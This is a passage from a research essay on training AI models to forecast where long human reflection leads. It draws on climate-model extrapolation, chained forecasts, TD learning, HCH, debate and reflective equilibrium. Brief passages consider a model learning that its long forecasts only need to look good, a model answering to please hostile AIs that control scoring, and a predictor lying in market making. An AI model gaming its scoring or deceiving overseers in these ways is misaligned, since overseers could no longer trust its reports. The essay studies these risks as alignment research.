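They wrote this down as an explicit rule that needs no training. It finds the closest earlier match to the last few points of the record and copies everything from there to the end of the record. If the forecast has to be longer, it repeats the copied section. They compared the rule with six foundation models on 135 chaotic systems, giving each method 512 points and asking for the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. The rule had lower errors than all six models and came closest to the true long-run distribution of states. Several of the foundation models drifted toward the average, like the direct forecasts of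 Wolff and colleagues.

Copying works because many chaotic systems keep returning close to states they have visited before. The distance to the closest earlier state depends on the length of the record and on the *dimension* of the attractor, which is roughly the number of independent ways the state can vary. Halving that distance takes about four times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty, and it extends the forecast only by the time an error takes to double.

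Close matches between past and present states of the whole atmosphere are too rare to forecast from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that skilful forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models forecast skilfully after training on around 40 years, so their skill can't come from near-repeats of the whole global state.

Foundation models differ in how well they reproduce long-run statistics. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) presents DynaMix, which can reproduce a new system's long-run behaviour from its context, although the copying rule did better in Zhang and Gilpin's comparison. *ChaosNexus* (2025) adds a term to the training score that compares the overall distribution of predicted states with the true one. Without that term, long forecasts lost the shape of the attractor.

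Both approaches assume that the future will statistically resemble the record. DynaMix has severe difficulty when the statistics change over time or the system passes a tipping point. The copying rule can't produce a state that isn't in the record. A model that forecasts someone's reflection by finding similar episodes in their past would have the same limitation, and its forecasts could look convincing as long as the person kept returning to thoughts they'd had before.

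### Warmer climates

Accurate simulation is much harder when the conditions themselves change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, most trained only on data from before 2015. Most had smaller biases than a standard physics model on the historical climate, but several underestimated the warming between 2015 and 2024, which was outside their training period.

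The researchers then warmed the oceans everywhere by 2°C or 4°C. The exact response is unknown, but in physics models the land consistently warms more than the sea. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM roughly reproduced this. ArchesWeather and its random version, ArchesWeatherGen, did not produce the extra warming on land, and in three other models the land implausibly cooled. NeuralGCM-HRD contains a conventional physics solver but DLESyM doesn't, so built-in physics alone doesn't explain the difference. Models that had performed similarly on the recorded climate differed on whether the land warmed or cooled.

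McGibbon and colleagues found that ACE2.5-ERA5 had learned to predict much of the past warming from its carbon dioxide input, which helps explain how a model can fit that warming for the wrong reason. Ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together in the historical data. When the researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the oceans warm as observed, the model produced only about half of the observed warming trend. This drop is too large, because warmer oceans should also warm the land. The model did get one real effect of carbon dioxide broadly right, the cooling of the upper atmosphere.

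Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of their comparison because it rises steadily, so a model can use it as a clock and learn when particular events happened, such as strong El Niños. A model of reflection that received the date, or the number of hours someone had been thinking, could make the same mistake.

Developers can avoid much of this problem if they have examples of the changed conditions. For *ACE2-SOM* (2024), researchers trained a model on physics simulations with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its present level. The model then simulated a climate at three times the present level without drifting and with only small biases. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports a similar success with a newer model. But three lies between two and four, and the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes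 the ACE2-SOM test as interpolation. The training data must cover the combinations of conditions the model will be used in. Climate scientists can generate those data with a physics model, but this isn't possible for reflection.

### Records and stronger storms

Early AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect model of the average would show this pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence that the models could not go beyond their training data. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C. The best single forecast is 40°C, and anyone who checks it only on the days that reach 42°C will find it two degrees too low.

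Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles because an ensemble can give a record some probability even when its average is below it. They tested temperature and wind over land in 2022, and defined a record as a value beyond any at that place in that calendar month since 1979. For heat and cold, the AI models beat ECMWF's physics ensemble at almost every lead time and size of record. For wind, their advantage faded for larger records and longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found an AI advantage for record heat at every lead time.

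These results are encouraging, but a local record isn't always new to a model trained on the whole world, because a temperature that is unprecedented in one region may be common in another.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues separated the two cases by training versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then testing them on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. These versions forecast ordinary weather as well as the original did, but could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there. It could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins, but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. For reflection, the equivalent of strong storms in another basin would be records of other people who had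 thought for just as long.

Newer models are much better at predicting where cyclones go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 cyclones. On the 41 storms from 2025 with enough matching forecasts, Google's FGN model gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble about 90% of the time. FGN still predicted peak winds that were too weak, as did GenCast, another AI model. Both models were trained mainly on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, and later training on more detailed data did not remove the bias.

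## Chaining short predictions into long ones

A model that can forecast one week ahead can forecast two weeks ahead by starting again from its own forecast. If G(x, n) is the predicted state n steps after state x, then

G(x, 2n) = G(G(x, n), n).

Repeating this extends the forecast to 4n steps, then 8n, and 13 doublings are enough to get from a week to a century. So far this is only a rollout with large steps. But developers can also train a predictor to reach 2n steps in one jump, using the two-jump forecast as its target, and then use that predictor to make targets for 4n. The looped models that learned to solve long problems from their own answers to shorter ones relied on a similar idea.

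Chaining assumes that the model also predicts well from the midpoint, G(x, n). A model trained only on the first week of people's thinking may predict the second week poorly.

### Training today's forecast on tomorrow's

*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning), a standard method in reinforcement learning, adjusts each forecast toward the next one. Arun gives the update rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

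V(s) is the forecast in state s, s′ is the next state, and r is any reward received on the way. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far the forecast moves. For predicting a single final outcome, r is 0 and γ is 1. The forecast then moves a fraction α of the way toward the forecast in the next state or, at the last step, toward the outcome.

Suppose a process goes from A to B to C and then ends in "yes", which counts as 1. All three forecasts start at 0.5, α is 0.5, and each pass updates A, then B, then C.

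| Pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.938 |

The outcome affects C on the first pass, B on the second and A on the third, and all three forecasts eventually approach 1. This works even if no record covers a complete run. One record could go from A to B, another from B to C, and a third from C to the outcome. The longest record that reaches the outcome would then cover one step, but the forecast from A would cover three. Researchers call this joining of records *stitching*.

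If nobody had recorded what happens after C, all three forecasts would stay at 0.5, because they would already be equal and every update would be zero.

### An election in three links

Arun's proposal, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, is for a model whose developers can check only forecasts that resolve within about a month. For example, on August 7, 2032, they might want to know who will win the presidential election on November 7. They ask the model what it will forecast on September 7 about its October 7 forecast. On September 7 they ask what it will forecast on October 7, and on October 7 they ask who will win. They score each answer against the next one, and the October answer against the election result. They can therefore score every answer within a month, although the first is about an election three months away.

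Arun mainly wants to draw out an ability the model already has. The model may be able to forecast three months ahead but have learned in training that its long forecasts only need to look good. If so, the scheme could help even before training, provided the model believes the developers will score it as promised. But nobody can assume that a model can already predict where a century of reflection leads.

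The last forecast has to be scored against the real result. Otherwise the model could forecast anything, as long as its later forecasts matched. Whoever controls the final score therefore controls the whole chain. If the model expected hostile AIs to be running the scoring by November, its best-scoring answer in August would be whatever those AIs would reward. Similarly, if a chain of forecasts about reflection ended with a panel's opinion of what people would conclude, it would predict the panel's opinion rather than people's actual conclusions.

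A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies consult the same forecaster, which predicts that their competitors will speed up, and each company speeds up in response. Similarly, people who hear what they would supposedly believe after a century of thought might adopt that belief just because it was predicted.

Some errors enter the chain only once, such as not knowing enough about elections. Others enter at every link. Suppose the model has a slight preference for high probabilities and chooses its forecast p to maximize its expected score plus a small bonus, bp. Arun notes that this bias compounds linearly under one common scoring rule and exponentially under another. If q is the forecast that the model expects to give next, its best choices are:

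- p = q + b/2 under the *Brier score*, which penalizes the squared distance from the outcome
- p = q + bp(1 − p) under the *log score*, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

Under the Brier score, each link adds the same amount to the forecast, so a bias of one percentage point per link raises a 1% forecast to 11% after ten links and 51% after fifty. Under the log score, each link multiplies a small probability by about the same factor. With b = 0.1, a 1% forecast rises to 2.8% after ten links and about 64% after fifty.

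Training should reduce such a bias, because each forecast differs from the next one in the same direction and the developers see the difference within a month.

### Forecasts that agree with one another

A good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. Its probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. For example, a 60% forecast that a candidate will win is consistent if a good poll, which has a 60% chance, would raise it to 80% and a bad poll, which has a 40% chance, would lower it to 30%. If forecasts of 60% rise to 70% on average over many elections, the forecaster is biased, and developers can discover this before the election results are known.

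This test is attractive for reflection because it can expose a failure long before the process ends. Developers could ask a model what each of a thousand volunteers would conclude after a century of reflection, let the volunteers think for a week, show the model what they wrote, and ask again. The model's revisions should average out to about zero.

A forecaster that gives the same answer to every question, such as 50%, also passes the test. The test can reveal a contradiction between two predictions in a chain, but a chain without contradictions can still predict the wrong endpoint.

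### Joining halves

TD learning carries information back one step at a time, so a goal T steps away needs about T rounds of updates. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, reduce this to about log₂T rounds in the best case, or 20 for a million steps, by joining two halves at a midpoint. They work on agents, such as simulated robots, that learn from recorded movements how to get from any state to any other in the fewest steps. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for any midpoint w

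d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

and the two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route.

Using fewer rounds can reduce accumulated error, since each round fits a network to another estimate. Suppose every fit overestimates a distance by 1%. Joining halves reaches a goal 1,024 steps away in ten doublings, so its estimate is about 10% too high. Adding one step at a time would give an estimate of about 2.7 million steps. But joining halves has no advantage if each fit instead adds a fixed error of 0.01 steps, because both methods then end up about 10 steps too high.

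Choosing the best midpoint from all possible states also fails in practice, because the search tends to find states that the network overvalues. Park and colleagues therefore use only midpoints on the recorded path between the start and the goal. This made the method work on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, but it limits learning to pairs of states that a single record already connects. To join pieces from different records, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) has to add a second training objective, which carries values back a fixed number of steps at a time. Halving therefore makes learning more accurate within the training horizon, but is not enough on its own to go beyond it.

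Joining halves can also produce a chain that is wrong even though its parts fit together perfectly. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A but ten steps from B, so the whole trip takes either 2 steps or 11. The value of a trip is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which makes the true average 0.938. The halving rule settles on 0.980, the value of the two-step trip, because it treats landing at A as something the agent can choose. More data does not correct this error, because the rule would still pick the shorter trip.

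Chowdhury and colleagues fix this by adding a one-step TD target, which averages over both destinations. The consistency test would detect the mistake for the same reason, since the forecasts made one step later average less than the first forecast implies. A forecast of reflection could go wrong as in the teleporter example if it were always built by joining the pieces that led most directly to some conclusion. It would then show what people could come to believe if they happened to meet the right arguments in the right order, which may be very different from what they probably would believe.

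### Agents trained on short trips

The most direct experiments on chaining test whether an agent that has practised short trips can make long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can do this if its distance estimates always obey the inequality above. Such an agent makes the same move toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the route. If it acts perfectly toward every goal within distance c, it also does so within 2c, then 4c, and so on. The proof requires the short trips to work from every state, and it does not cover states missing from training.

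Real networks succeed less often each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for the best method, which had the inequality built in, and about 0.5 for some more ordinary ones. They point out that 0.5 is a critical value. The range of distances also doubles each time, so the sum of the success rates over all distances has no upper limit when η is 0.5 or more.

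Even so, the success rate at any particular distance can still be tiny. Going from a week to a century is an extrapolation factor of 5,200, or about 12.3 doublings. If each doubling kept 80% of the success rate (η = 0.8), 6% of the original success would remain. Keeping 90% of it would require η to be above 0.99. When Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away, it reached some goals further away, but no method extrapolated perfectly.

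Later work has done better in mazes. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on recorded trips across at most four cells of a maze and tested them on trips that could cross all of it. Its model predicts which state an agent will be in after a random number of steps. The model learns partly from later states in the recordings and partly from its own predictions starting at those states. Its predictions then serve as extra practice goals for the agents, which learn by imitating the recorded trips.

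Success rose from 31% to 79% on average across four mazes, and from 0% to 54% in the largest. The average was only 46% with practice goals from one-step rollouts, 45% with pure TD training, and 37% with goals from a model trained only on real later states. Prediction errors grew quickly with distance for both one-step rollouts and pure TD training. So it helps to make each link as long as the records allow before the model relies on its own predictions. However, the short trips together covered the mazes, so the agent could make the long trips without entering unfamiliar areas.

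Chaining can fail when it leads to states unlike any seen in training. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes from one quarter of a board to a neighbouring quarter, then tested them on carrying boxes to the opposite quarter, which takes two such moves. An agent trained by TD learning almost always succeeded with one box but never with four. With four, it often carried one box on toward the opposite quarter while the others were still behind, which produced an arrangement it had never seen in training. It had learned both moves but skipped the point between them, when all the boxes are in the neighbouring quarter.

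In a second task, agents trained to move two boxes had to move three, which they could do without entering unfamiliar states. Some methods that learn only from complete recorded outcomes did nearly as well as TD learning in this task. Using larger networks improved the results more than changing the method did, so scale may solve part of the problem.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also question the usual picture of stitching, in which two recorded paths cross and the agent switches from one to the other. An ant crawling on paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room rarely does, because it moves in three dimensions. States of mind can differ in far more ways than positions in a room, so two people's may never match exactly. A model that joins one person's first week of thought to another's second week has to treat two different states of mind as similar enough, and there may be no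 record that shows whether they were.

### A tree of people who each think briefly

Another way to chain short pieces is to divide a question among many people. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh is consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment.

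If every copy thinks for an hour and asks ten questions, a tree with seven levels contains 1,111,111 hours of thought, more than the about 880,000 hours in a century.

*Iterated amplification* trains a model to approximate such a tree. Developers train the model to imitate a person who answers questions with help from several copies of the current model. They then give the person copies of the new model and repeat. Each round can add a level to the tree, and each training target requires only a short piece of human thought beyond the answers the model can already give. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as powerful AI assistants that only try to help their operators, so predicting reflection is not the method's main purpose.

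A tree of answers can be consistent and still wrong, just as a chain can. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that many patterns of answers, some of them strange, might satisfy the definition of HCH. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. Suppose a person who has to work out 100 + 100 asks a copy for 2 × 100, and that copy asks another for 100 + 100. If the last copy has no time left and guesses 150, everyone above passes on 150, however long the line is. Hubinger agreed that people have to break questions into smaller ones. Otherwise several sets of answers can be self-consistent, and whatever selects among them strongly influences the result.

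### Debate and the sum of N numbers

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Shah argued that debate can settle much larger questions than market making can with the same amount of text. His example is finding the sum of N numbers when each argument may add only two numbers.

In a debate, one model states the total and the sums of the two halves of the list, and the person checks that the two sums add up to the total. If the other model disagrees, it picks the half it disputes, and the first model splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, a dispute over a million numbers narrows to a single addition that the person can check. The transcript grows with log N. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the arguments have to cover nearly every addition, and the transcript grows with N.

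Hubinger replied that market making could do even better if arguments were allowed to cite the predictor's own estimates. One such argument would be that a list's total must equal the predictor's sum for the first half plus its sum for the second. If the predictor is right about short lists, this argument makes it right about lists twice as long, and so on. It would then give the correct total at once for a list of any length.

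Shah objected that the person would have to trust estimates they cannot check, many of which would be wrong during training. The predictor could even use "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" to support each other. Another participant expected correct answers to spread from short lists to longer ones, because people would find the simplest arguments most convincing. This seems plausible for sums, but Shah doubted that anyone could identify the simpler cases of most other questions. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

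In principle, debate could shorten a process in the same way. One model describes where a person's thinking would stand after fifty years and after a century, and the other picks the half that contains the mistake. Repeating this twenty times narrows the century, or 880,000 hours, to about an hour. The judge would then have to decide whether an hour of thought leads from one described state of mind to the next. The judge could ask a volunteer about an hour in the first week, but would have nobody to ask about an hour in the sixtieth year.

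### Thinking that may not divide

Some questions clearly divide into parts. Someone choosing where to live among hundreds of cities could have one copy check the safety of each neighbourhood, another check prices, and others compare the reports. A sequential process can also fit into a tree if one copy works out the first half and passes the resulting state to another. But the state has to fit into a message that the next copy can read within its hour.

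Human thought may not meet this condition. Suppose a brain has a hidden memory, and each thought scrambles that memory by a rule the person can't observe. The person can report their conclusions but not the memory that will shape the next ones. A copy of the person given only the report would continue differently, and it would be very hard for a model to learn the rule from such reports. Philosophical intuition could be partly like this, because people often can't say why an argument that once convinced them no longer does.

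Supporters of amplification can reply that the tree only needs to give answers as good as an expert's, and a large team might manage that without copying a long train of thought. They can also say that "what a person would think after 10,000 years" is badly defined, so HCH may be the better definition of considered judgment.

These replies are good for someone who wants a capable assistant, but much weaker for predicting what particular people would conclude, because a team that reasons well in a different way could reach a different conclusion.

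### When nobody observes the end

A chain can have a fixed end even if nobody ever reflects for a century. Let V₀(s) be the view that a person in state s holds now, which developers can learn by asking. Let Vₙ(s) be the forecast of that person's view after n more hours. If s′ is the person's state an hour later, then

Vₙ(s) = the average of Vₙ₋₁(s′) over the states that might follow.

Developers can train the one-hour forecast on real answers, the two-hour forecast on one-hour forecasts made an hour later, and so on up to 880,000 hours. Each training example needs at most an hour of recorded thought.

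But the equation has to hold for every state along the way, including states of mind that people would reach only after decades of reflection. Records of people's first weeks contain no hours that start from such states, so the model would have to extrapolate to them. The test with a thousand volunteers would not reveal errors in that extrapolation, because none of the volunteers would reach those states in a week. To check the later predictions in the chain, developers would need either records of people who had already reflected for decades or a good reason to think that an hour of thought changes such people in the same way it changes anyone else.

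Predicting the view that people would eventually settle on is harder still. This requires some examples of people who have finished changing their minds, because the chain can't end with whatever people think now. Without those examples, the forecasts have the same problem as A, B and C with no recorded outcome, where 0.5 or any other number satisfies every update.

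## Whether human reflection has an endpoint

Forecasting the view that people would eventually settle on makes sense only if they would settle on one. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several possible endpoints for long reflection, which differ in who does the thinking, where it starts and what makes it stop.

### What would count as the end

The philosopher John Rawls described *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgments, meaning moral judgments made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They look for general principles that explain these judgments, and when the two conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which mostly tidies up the person's first judgments, from the wide version that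 Rawls preferred, in which the person considers every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. New arguments lead to new versions of a principle, which lead to further arguments, so in practice a person can be in equilibrium only with respect to the arguments they have encountered.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a very powerful AI the goal of finding out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would start with a model of each living person's mind. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for B if he knew more. In harder cases, the AI would need to simulate years of learning and argument.

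Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could stop extrapolating people's wishes once those wishes agree and people's more distant future selves don't object. If that never happens, the AI tries evaluating things in a different order. If that also fails, it gives up, because humanity apparently doesn't want anything in this sense.

*Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The process starts from a mathematical model of one person, who has a hypothetical, enormously powerful computer and as much time as they like. It ends when that person gives an answer.

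The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have written about a *long reflection*, in which a civilization safe from catastrophe takes as long as it needs, perhaps many centuries, to work out what future it wants. The reflection starts from whatever people believe at that time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord does not require the reflection to finish. People need enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step, and if some disagreements never go away, they should look for a future that suits the remaining views as well as possible.

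Reflective equilibrium is the only one of these processes that ends because views have stopped changing. Yudkowsky's process ends in agreement, Christiano's ends with a decision to answer, and Ord's ends with enough confidence to act. A model trained to forecast one of these endpoints could be wrong about the others, even for the same people.

None of these proposals guarantees a single endpoint. Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that the course of their reflection could affect which they reached. Yudkowsky allowed that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change the long-run result. *What I Think, If Not Why* uses the plural when it describes the aim as combining the "possible reflective equilibria" of the whole species.

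### One view, several, or none

Reflection on some questions should converge. Suppose two people both want fewer road deaths but disagree about a speed limit, because one thinks it saves lives and the other thinks it makes no difference. If both would accept the results of a good enough study, they will end up agreeing whatever they read first.

On other questions, the order could decide the outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with the rule that they must help a stranger if at least two of three things are true: the need is urgent, helping is easy, and nobody else can help. They also share two intuitions that conflict with this rule. They feel they must help when the need is urgent, even if helping is hard and others could do it. They feel free to refuse when the need isn't urgent, even if helping is easy and nobody else can do it.

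Ann considers the urgent case first and relaxes the rule so that one condition is enough. Under the new rule, she must help in the other case too. She won't reverse the verdict she has just reached, so she drops her intuition about that other case. Ben considers the cases in the opposite order, tightens the rule to require all three conditions, and then drops the intuition about the urgent case. Each now has a rule that fits all their remaining judgments, but they disagree on six of the eight combinations of conditions.

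The order mattered because neither of them reconsidered a verdict or tried a different kind of rule. The rule "Help if the need is urgent" fits both intuitions, and a more flexible thinker could find it starting from either case.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten thinkers much like Ann and Ben. Each case was a list of yes-or-no features, and each rule accepted every case close enough to a central example. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, a thinker could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central example or change how close a case had to be. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding rules that accept or reject every case.

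Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every thinker reached an equilibrium, but the whole group rarely reached the same one. It did so only when the thinkers had a great deal in common, such as their intuitions, starting rule and ways of resolving conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter didn't let thinkers reverse a verdict, to make equilibrium easier to reach, since thinkers who could reopen old cases might never finish. That restriction makes early choices permanent and could exaggerate the effect of the path. The thinkers also never talked to one another.

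Small differences in starting opinion can matter as much as order. Suppose people read mostly what supports the side they lean toward, so that each round of reading changes their probability x for a claim to 3x² − 2x³. After four rounds, someone who started at 0.49 is at about 0.45 and someone who started at 0.51 is at about 0.55, so a model with a training horizon of four rounds would be trained only on the period when the two nearly agree. After twelve rounds, the first person is within 0.001 of 0 and the second is within 0.001 of 1.

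Some evidence suggests that the order in which people consider cases affects their moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people who learn about such effects can correct for them. The study doesn't show whether the differences in judgment would last through years of further thought.

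Reflection might also drift forever. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* argued that values adapt to people's surroundings, including their culture. New values then change the culture, so the two could keep changing together without ever reaching a final state. Music may work like this, since each generation of composers reacts to what the last one wrote. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a cellular automaton would die out. The hunter-gatherer would have to learn a great deal before wanting to know that, and further learning could keep producing new wishes.

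Finally, people can settle because they stop listening. Someone might join a political movement that treats doubt as betrayal, and never change their mind again. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that this can also happen by accident. Balancing respect for traditional cultures against individual freedom is hard, and dropping one of the two values is much easier. Once a thinker has done that, their remaining values give them no reason to bring it back.

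Over a long process, such accidents add up. If a person has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing a particular value, they have about a 63% chance of losing it within a century. The danger would be much smaller if lost values sometimes came back, just as agents that can recover from mistakes do better on long tasks.

A record of a settled opinion doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers would have to run the same person's reflection several times in different orders, then test whether strong new arguments could still change the settled view. They could do this with a language model but not with a person, because a person can't start over.

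### Choosing a procedure

If different procedures lead to different views, someone has to say which of them counts. One popular answer is that what matters for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection, a position known as *idealizing subjectivism*. Some philosophers who find this attractive also see a problem with it, which we can set out in four premises:

1. People's present values are incomplete and often conflict, so reflection can't simply read them off.
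2. If the outcome of ideal reflection is what makes an answer right, nobody can choose a procedure by checking whether it gives right answers.
3. Several reasonable procedures could lead the same person to different values.
4. To choose among them, the person must rely on the facts alone, on their present preferences, or on the preferences they would have after reflection, and none of these is enough.

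If all four are true, none of the procedures has a special claim to reveal what the person really values. The person has to decide how much authority to give each procedure.

A defender could reject premise 1 by saying that people already have a method of working out what they value, even if they have never put it into words. Reflection would then consist only of applying that method. This is plausible for someone with firm commitments, but less so for someone whose choice at a difficult point would depend on their mood.

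A defender could answer premise 2 by borrowing standards from fields where people can check the answers. For example, perhaps we should prefer simple moral theories because simple theories have done well in physics. But that success is evidence about the physical world, and there may be no reason to expect simple theories to do as well with values.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model in which a simulated thinker chooses the theory that best combines simplicity with fit to its current commitments. The thinker then revises those commitments to fit the theory while staying close to the ones it started with, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This stopping rule is exact, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give simplicity, fit and closeness to the starting commitments.

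Premise 3 is a claim about what would happen, and nobody has run the procedures. It could be false if most of them converge.

Premise 4 covers three options. Knowing all the facts would prevent mistakes like Fred's, but complete information about two careers doesn't determine how someone should weigh adventure against security. A mind that could hold all the facts might also be so unlike the original person's that the person would have little reason to trust its tastes. Present preferences are no better a guide, because they can also conflict about procedures. Relying on them would also mean that someone who wants to stop thinking early couldn't be criticized for it.

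Relying on the preferences people would have after reflection seems circular, because we first need to know which process of reflection to use. Yudkowsky proposes starting with improvements that don't require a definition of wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. An AI would then ask the improved person what wisdom is, extrapolate them in that direction, and ask again until the answer is stable. This avoids the circularity, but Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable answers. Asking whether the final person approves of the process doesn't help, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would approve too.

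The strongest reply is that the idea of an endpoint can be vague and still have clear cases. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, yet some people are clearly bald. If almost every reasonable procedure for reflection would lead a person to reject cruelty for fun, that person has good grounds to reject it now, however much the procedures disagree about other things.

### Settled but mistaken

A belief can stop changing and still be false. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this in 1990, thousands of readers wrote to insist that the odds were even, and many kept insisting after further explanations. The mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly accepted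 the answer only after seeing a computer simulation, a kind of check that isn't available for most moral questions.

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979. He argued that people's confidence in their first judgments is no evidence that the judgments are right, so a set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. Defenders reply that someone who has considered every relevant argument is at least better placed than someone who has considered few, and that any test for removing bad judgments in advance would itself need a defence. These are good reasons to reflect, but they don't show that the result of reflection is true.

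A process that searches for persuasive arguments makes the problem worse. In *AI safety via market making*, the loop ends once predictions stop changing. Hubinger grants that it could settle on a view supported by false arguments that people find more convincing than true ones, and proposes cross-examination as a remedy. Each argument comes with a copy of the model that wrote it, which later arguers can question and inspect. Exposing a lie should move the prediction a long way, and training rewards such moves, so lying should no longer be a good strategy.

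This might work well against lies. It would help less when no model notices an honest mistake, or when a correct rebuttal is too long for the person to follow. In either case, the predictor could forecast the person's final opinion perfectly and still give a false answer.

If ideal reflection *defines* what a person should value, the final values can't be false in the same way. The objection then becomes that the process was not a good one, which again depends on the choice of procedure.

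### Where agreement is likely

There are good reasons to expect reflection to converge on some questions. Many moral disagreements depend on factual mistakes, and others on poor reasoning or on impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky expects more knowledge and better thinking to remove many of these disagreements. He also suggests that kindness adds up across people, because people who care about everyone want compatible things, while hatred cancels out, because hostile groups want opposite things.

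People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. In later work, Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles. Religious freedom is a plausible example. A believer may support it because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state has no business judging beliefs. A forecaster could predict that they would agree on the policy without knowing which of their deeper views would survive reflection.

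Two people who reach different equilibria can often make further progress. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that they trace their reasoning back to where it diverged and ask whether either now wants to revise that step. Ann and Ben would probably discover their dropped intuitions this way, and might then find the rule about urgency. If they were still content with both routes, Scanlon would say that both views could be justified.

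History offers some support for convergence, such as the near-universal rejection of slavery in public morality. But this is weak evidence that people would reach the same view independently, because the societies that now agree have influenced one another for centuries. Baumgaertner and Lassiter likewise suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through interaction. Conversation can spread a view because the argument for it is good or merely because it gained followers early.

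### What a forecast should contain

If a person could reach several endpoints, the right forecast is a probability for each. Let s be the person's starting state, π the procedure and h a possible course of reflection. The probability of ending with view v is then

P(v | s, π) = the sum of P(h | s, π) over every h that ends in v.

If a procedure presents the two cases to Ann or Ben in random order, each final rule has a probability of 50%. If it always presents the urgent case first, Ann's rule is certain. The forecast for the same person therefore depends on the procedure.

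A single best guess can be badly misleading here. Ann ends up requiring one condition and Ben three, so a model trained to minimize squared error would predict two, which is the rule they both started with and later abandoned. Weather models trained to minimize squared error blur storms for the same reason.

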